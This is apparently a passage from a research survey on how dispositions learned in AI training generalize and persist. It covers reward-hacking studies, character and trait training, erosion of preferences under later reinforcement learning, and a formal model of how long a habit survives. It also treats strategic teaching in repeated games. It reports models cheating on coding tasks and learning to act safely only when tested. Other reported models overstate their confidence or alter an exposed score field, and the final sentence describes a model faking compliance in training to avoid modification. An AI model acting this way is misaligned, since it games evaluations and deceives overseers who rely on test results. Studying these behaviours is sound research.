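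Other experiments found almost no wider effect. gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 learned to cheat on a more varied set of coding tasks, without documents or hints about the cheats, and scored close to zero on the same six tests. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a similar result for models that had first been through character training, which gives a model particular values and preferences. After reinforcement learning that rewarded misbehaviour, the rate of egregious misalignment outside the training tasks stayed at or below 0.5%.

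These studies differed in their models, their tasks and how the models learned to cheat, so it is unclear which difference matters. The results do show that cheating alone is not enough to predict that a model will misbehave elsewhere.

### What later training wears away

Later training can remove a tendency that earlier training introduced. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test in which researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini, between pretraining and reinforcement learning, on documents about AI systems taking misaligned actions. The model became less aligned in situations close to those in the documents, and a checkpoint saved at that point would have shown this. But the effect tended to disappear after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and it didn't carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour.

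Further training can also erode one preference in a model while another lasts. The models in *It's Just a Small Weapon* had learned to prefer six particular cheeses and to favour the American option when offered a choice. After a control run of reinforcement learning with harmless prompts, they still chose the cheeses 90.0% to 99.7% of the time. Their preference for the American option fell to between 18.8% and 89.0%, even though nothing in that training rewarded the opposite.

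The erosion was greater when the grader scored answers against a constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave. Those models ended up choosing the American option 18.8% to 52.3% of the time. One possible explanation is that graders tend to reward a neutral tone, which conflicts with a national preference but not with a taste in cheese. Even a tiny effect on reward could be enough, because small disadvantages add up over a training run.

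How a model learned a behavior may also affect whether the behavior lasts. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four small environments with loopholes. Models learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate their confidence in their answers, to copy text that scored highly on an automatic metric, and to alter an exposed score field. In several cases, these tricks were harder to remove from models that discovered them through reinforcement learning than from models that learned them by imitating another model.

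The tricks also sometimes left scores on the intended task unchanged, or even improved them. Developers who tracked only those scores could therefore miss both that a trick had appeared and that it had persisted.

### Training good traits

If cheating can spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it, good behaviour might spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model turn them into difficult conversations in 12 fields. In one example, a user asks whether a medical study that the model cited earlier is real. To score well, the model must withdraw the claim plainly without inventing a new source.

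The experiment compared two models trained with the same amount of computing power. One received the standard mixture of training data, and the other received the same mixture with 5% replaced by the new conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Its improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and it did significantly worse on three.

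The training also carried over between fields. In another run, the 5% contained only conversations about health, yet the model improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating in code and deception in its reasoning. When the researchers instead left out everything about health and science, the model still improved on health tests.

This is good evidence that the trained behaviour carried over to new situations, but it doesn't establish why. A model would improve on these tests if it had come to care about honesty, but also if it had become better at recognising what evaluators approve of. Many different researchers built the tests and used different scoring methods, which counts somewhat against the second explanation.

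It is also unclear how far the tests measure a single disposition. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between tests was only about 0.11, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This is still more than chance would produce, since a single common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% in shuffled data. Models seem to have some general tendencies, but a model's score on one alignment test does little to predict its score on another.

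None of this shows that the traits would last, because the model kept receiving the new conversations throughout the run. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested persistence separately by training both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model with the trait training kept higher alignment scores afterwards. This could reflect its better starting point, but its scores also fell by less. It was also harder to push towards bad behaviour with hostile prompts, though it still responded to prompts that asked for good behaviour. The researchers say that isolating the cause of this resistance will take more work.

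### How much experience it takes to undo a habit

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) formally models when a learned disposition survives later training. In its model, copies of an agent choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each round, the environment rewards the same action for every copy, and only the copies that chose that action reproduce.

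Selection of this kind can favour agents that sometimes break the rule. Suppose the environment rewards following the rule in a share *q* of rounds, and that a type of agent follows it with probability *f*. In rounds that reward the rule, a fraction *f* of its copies reproduce, and in the other rounds 1 − *f* do. The type's long-run growth therefore depends on

*q* × ln *f* + (1 − *q*) × ln(1 − *f*)

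which is highest when *f* equals *q*. If the environment rewards the rule 90% of the time, agents that follow it 90% of the time do best. Agents that always follow it die out in the first round that rewards the task. A researcher who saw the successful agents break the rule in one case out of ten might think they were still learning it, but more training of the same kind would not make them stop.

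Brennan and colleagues then consider what happens when later training rewards only the task. The more experience an agent has accumulated, the harder its disposition is to reverse, though it can break the rule before its prevailing disposition changes. Limited memory makes the disposition easier to reverse. To illustrate this with a much simpler model than theirs, suppose an agent follows the rule as often as its remembered experience supported doing so, which was 90% of the time before the new training began.

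| Earlier experience | Memory | Task-only rounds until the agent follows the rule half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | Unlimited | 80 |
| 1,000 rounds | Unlimited | 800 |
| 1,000 rounds | Last 100 rounds | About 44 |

All three agents behave identically when the new training begins, so a researcher who tested them only then couldn't tell which would keep the rule longest. After 20 task-only rounds, the first agent still follows the rule 75% of the time, so it would look mostly well behaved even though it breaks the rule far more often than before. To find out how resistant a checkpoint's disposition is to change, researchers can briefly train a copy against that disposition and see how fast it changes, much as Jagadeesh and colleagues did with medical answers.

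Developers can also over-correct for a disposition that is still changing. Suppose a checkpoint overstates its confidence by 10 percentage points, so its developers subtract 10 points from every confidence figure it gives. If further training halves the model's bias, the corrected figures will be 5 points too low, or 10 points too low if training removes the bias.

### Players who teach

The learning rules described so far are based on past play, but a player who realises that the opponent is learning may choose a move to influence what the opponent learns. Camerer, Ho and Chong call this strategic teaching, and in 2002 they extended EWA to include "sophisticated" players who understand that others learn from experience.

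Suppose two people play the following game for 20 rounds. The first number in each cell is the teacher's payoff and the second is the learner's.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher plays Left | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Teacher plays Right | 0, 0 | 4, 3 |

The learner uses fictitious play and starts as if the teacher had already played Left twice, so it begins with Left. A teacher who always chooses the best reply to the learner's next move plays Left in every round and earns 40. A teacher who always plays Right earns nothing for three rounds. By then the learner puts the chance that the teacher will play Right at 60%, expects 1.8 from Right and 1.6 from Left, and switches to Right. The teacher then earns 4 in each of the remaining 17 rounds, or 68 in total.

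A researcher who fitted an ordinary learning rule to the teacher's choices would struggle to explain those three rounds, because Right paid nothing each time and Left would have paid 2. If the teacher's attractions for the two moves started out equal, EWA would never give Right more than a 50% chance. The researcher might conclude that the teacher started with a strong leaning towards Right, chose almost at random, or enjoyed playing Right for its own sake. All three explanations would be wrong, because the teacher wants exactly what the payoff table shows, but over 20 rounds.

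The mistake would matter if the game changed. Teaching lowers the teacher's payoff by 2 in each of the first three rounds and raises it by 2 in each later one, so it is worthwhile only if the game lasts more than six rounds. In a five-round game, the teacher would play Left from the start, whereas a player who simply liked Right would still play Right. Changing the opponent after every round has a similar effect, because the teacher can't benefit from what an opponent has learned. Roth and Erev's volunteers met a different opponent each time, so they had little reason to teach.

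An AI model that understands it is in training may do exactly what training rewards in order to avoid being modified, and then behave differently when it believes training is over, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains.
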